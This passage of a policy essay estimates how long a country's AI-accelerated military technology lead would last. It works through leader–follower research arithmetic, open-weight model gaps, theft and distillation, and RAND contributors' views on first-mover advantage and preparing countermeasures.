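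The two rows with slower research are for a discovery that the leader makes three years after the speed-up begins, when it has done 30 research-years of work. A follower that starts a year late and works at twice the normal speed needs 15 years to do the same work, so it finishes in year 16, 13 years after the leader. The delay is longer for later discoveries, because the leader adds ten research-years every year and the follower adds two. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a similar distinction in economics between temporary first-mover gains and self-reinforcing advantages.

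The thirteen-year window is probably too long, because the follower would see the weapon well before it ended. If the leader used the weapon in 2035, the follower could copy it instead of continuing to search. The two rows about late discovery assume that the leader uses the weapon as soon as it is ready, that the follower then needs six months to work out how to make it, and that the follower's own research has not already led it to the weapon. If the follower is only a year behind in every field, secrecy does not help the leader.

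All these figures assume that the follower has to copy the weapon. If it can instead field a countermeasure six months after the weapon first appears, the window is six months in every row.

The leader's advantage also depends on how quickly each side replaces its equipment. Suppose the leader keeps weapons for ten years and the follower for five, and both replace them steadily. The leader's average weapon is then five years old and the follower's is two and a half. If research moves at ten times its normal speed, that difference in age equals 25 years of normal research, which outweighs the ten years the leader gains from its earlier discoveries. The follower's force would therefore be more modern on average.

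A reader commenting on *National security is not international security* fairly objects that a lead equal to centuries of a rival's effort is very different from a lead of minutes or months. If research went a hundred times faster on both sides, a one-year lead would equal a century of science at today's pace. If the follower survived that year, it would still match each generation of technology a year after the leader.

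### When the window is long enough to exploit

A technological lead is useful only if the leading state can act on it before it ends. Even the one-sided Gulf War took almost seven months, including the coalition's preparations. A one-year lead would be long enough for a similar war only if the state had already decided to fight and had enough of the new weapon when the lead began.

In theory, the American nuclear monopoly lasted long enough to exploit, but most of it had passed by the time the stockpile reached a useful size. If the leader delays using a new weapon while it builds a stockpile, the follower has that time to catch up.

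The calculation suggests a leader could expect several usable years if there is no quick countermeasure and the follower either has much slower AI or takes much longer to build things. A surprise might also give the leader that long if the follower has been researching something else. Without any of these advantages, a one-year lead in AI gives the leader better forces most of the time but few safe opportunities to use them against a strong rival.

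A short lead in cyber warfare can bring benefits that outlast it. Richard Danzig calls first-mover advantage there "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The leading country can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them and plant backdoors in its rivals' software. Both would still be useful after a rival caught up, though the backdoors would last only until the rival found them.

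### How AI helps followers

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how far behind the follower's AI is. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set an upper limit on that gap, at least for countries with enough computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available American model had reached 93 days earlier. Several other major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they were released. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, 93 days produces about as much research as two and a half years would at the normal speed.

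Other measures give longer gaps:

| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests whose questions are private (same analysis) | 8 to 10 months |

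The difference between public and private test scores suggests that familiar questions make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. A military program with access to such models could be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

A follower also needs chips. Suppose it has the same model as the leader but only a tenth of the computing power. If a tenth of the research effort produces about a third of the progress, as it would if much of the work were duplicated, the follower's research runs at about three times the normal speed when the leader's runs at ten times. Even if the follower started only three months late, it would reach the leader's third-year discoveries almost seven years after the leader, and the shortage of chips would account for most of that delay.

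Countries that are behind can also steal the leader's technology. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in Kreps and colleagues that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. A country that steals a weapon's design still has to build the weapon, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

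*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that rivals can copy much of the American military's AI without theft, through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Military systems build on publicly released models, which a rival can query without breaking into the Pentagon's networks. Distillation would not reveal secret data or battle plans, but it could make the rival's researchers more productive.

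AI should help most with reverse engineering, where a follower has an example of the technology and has to work out how it was made. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in October 2026 in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the versions people were still using. A captured drone or a recording of a new radar signal would give an AI similar clues. The leader can use AI to disguise its equipment, but it cannot use a weapon for long without giving the enemy something to study.

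### What RAND's contributors say about moving first

In Kreps and colleagues, most contributors doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting military advantage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major powers to reach important AI milestones so close together that none could reshape the world before the others caught up. They add that a leader would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last, which would make bold action less attractive. Their expectation of a short gap is an assumption about AI models, and the public comparisons of 2026 support it fairly well. A country could still have a longer lead in factories or chips.

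Fearon emphasizes that physics, engineering, production and training all delay the use of a new idea. He therefore thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be to make the defense industry much more efficient. He accepts that early users could benefit, and compares them to Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also grants that a country able to find every hole in its own networks while disabling its rival's networks could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time.

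Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States build AGI first. As a fast follower, it could rely on espionage and try to put the technology to better use. Attacking American AI laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims about AGI could provoke an attack. Brundage also worries that a government might feel forced to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that faster, more open development could shorten it.

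### Preparing countermeasures in advance

Mueller and David Frelinger turned part of this argument into a proposal in April 2026. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make American AI companies and their infrastructure harder to disrupt, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. It is inspired by the Cold War developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mueller and Frelinger want the United States to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to keep its options open afterward, and they do not propose to win the race or slow it down.

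The history of radar and drones supports preparing to respond quickly to new weapons. Both sides repeatedly found countermeasures within months, and preparation could have made some of them faster. If a country normally needs a year to respond to a new weapon, and spare factories and reprogrammable equipment cut that to three months, its rival's lead shrinks by three-quarters. The country can make these preparations without knowing what the weapon will be.

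The proposal is less convincing for weapons that have no quick countermeasure. No amount of preparation would have let Japan counter the atomic bomb in August 1945, and a navy whose submarines suddenly became easy to find could not replace them in three months. In those cases, a country would need something already in service that does not share the weakness, such as mobile launchers in addition to its submarines.
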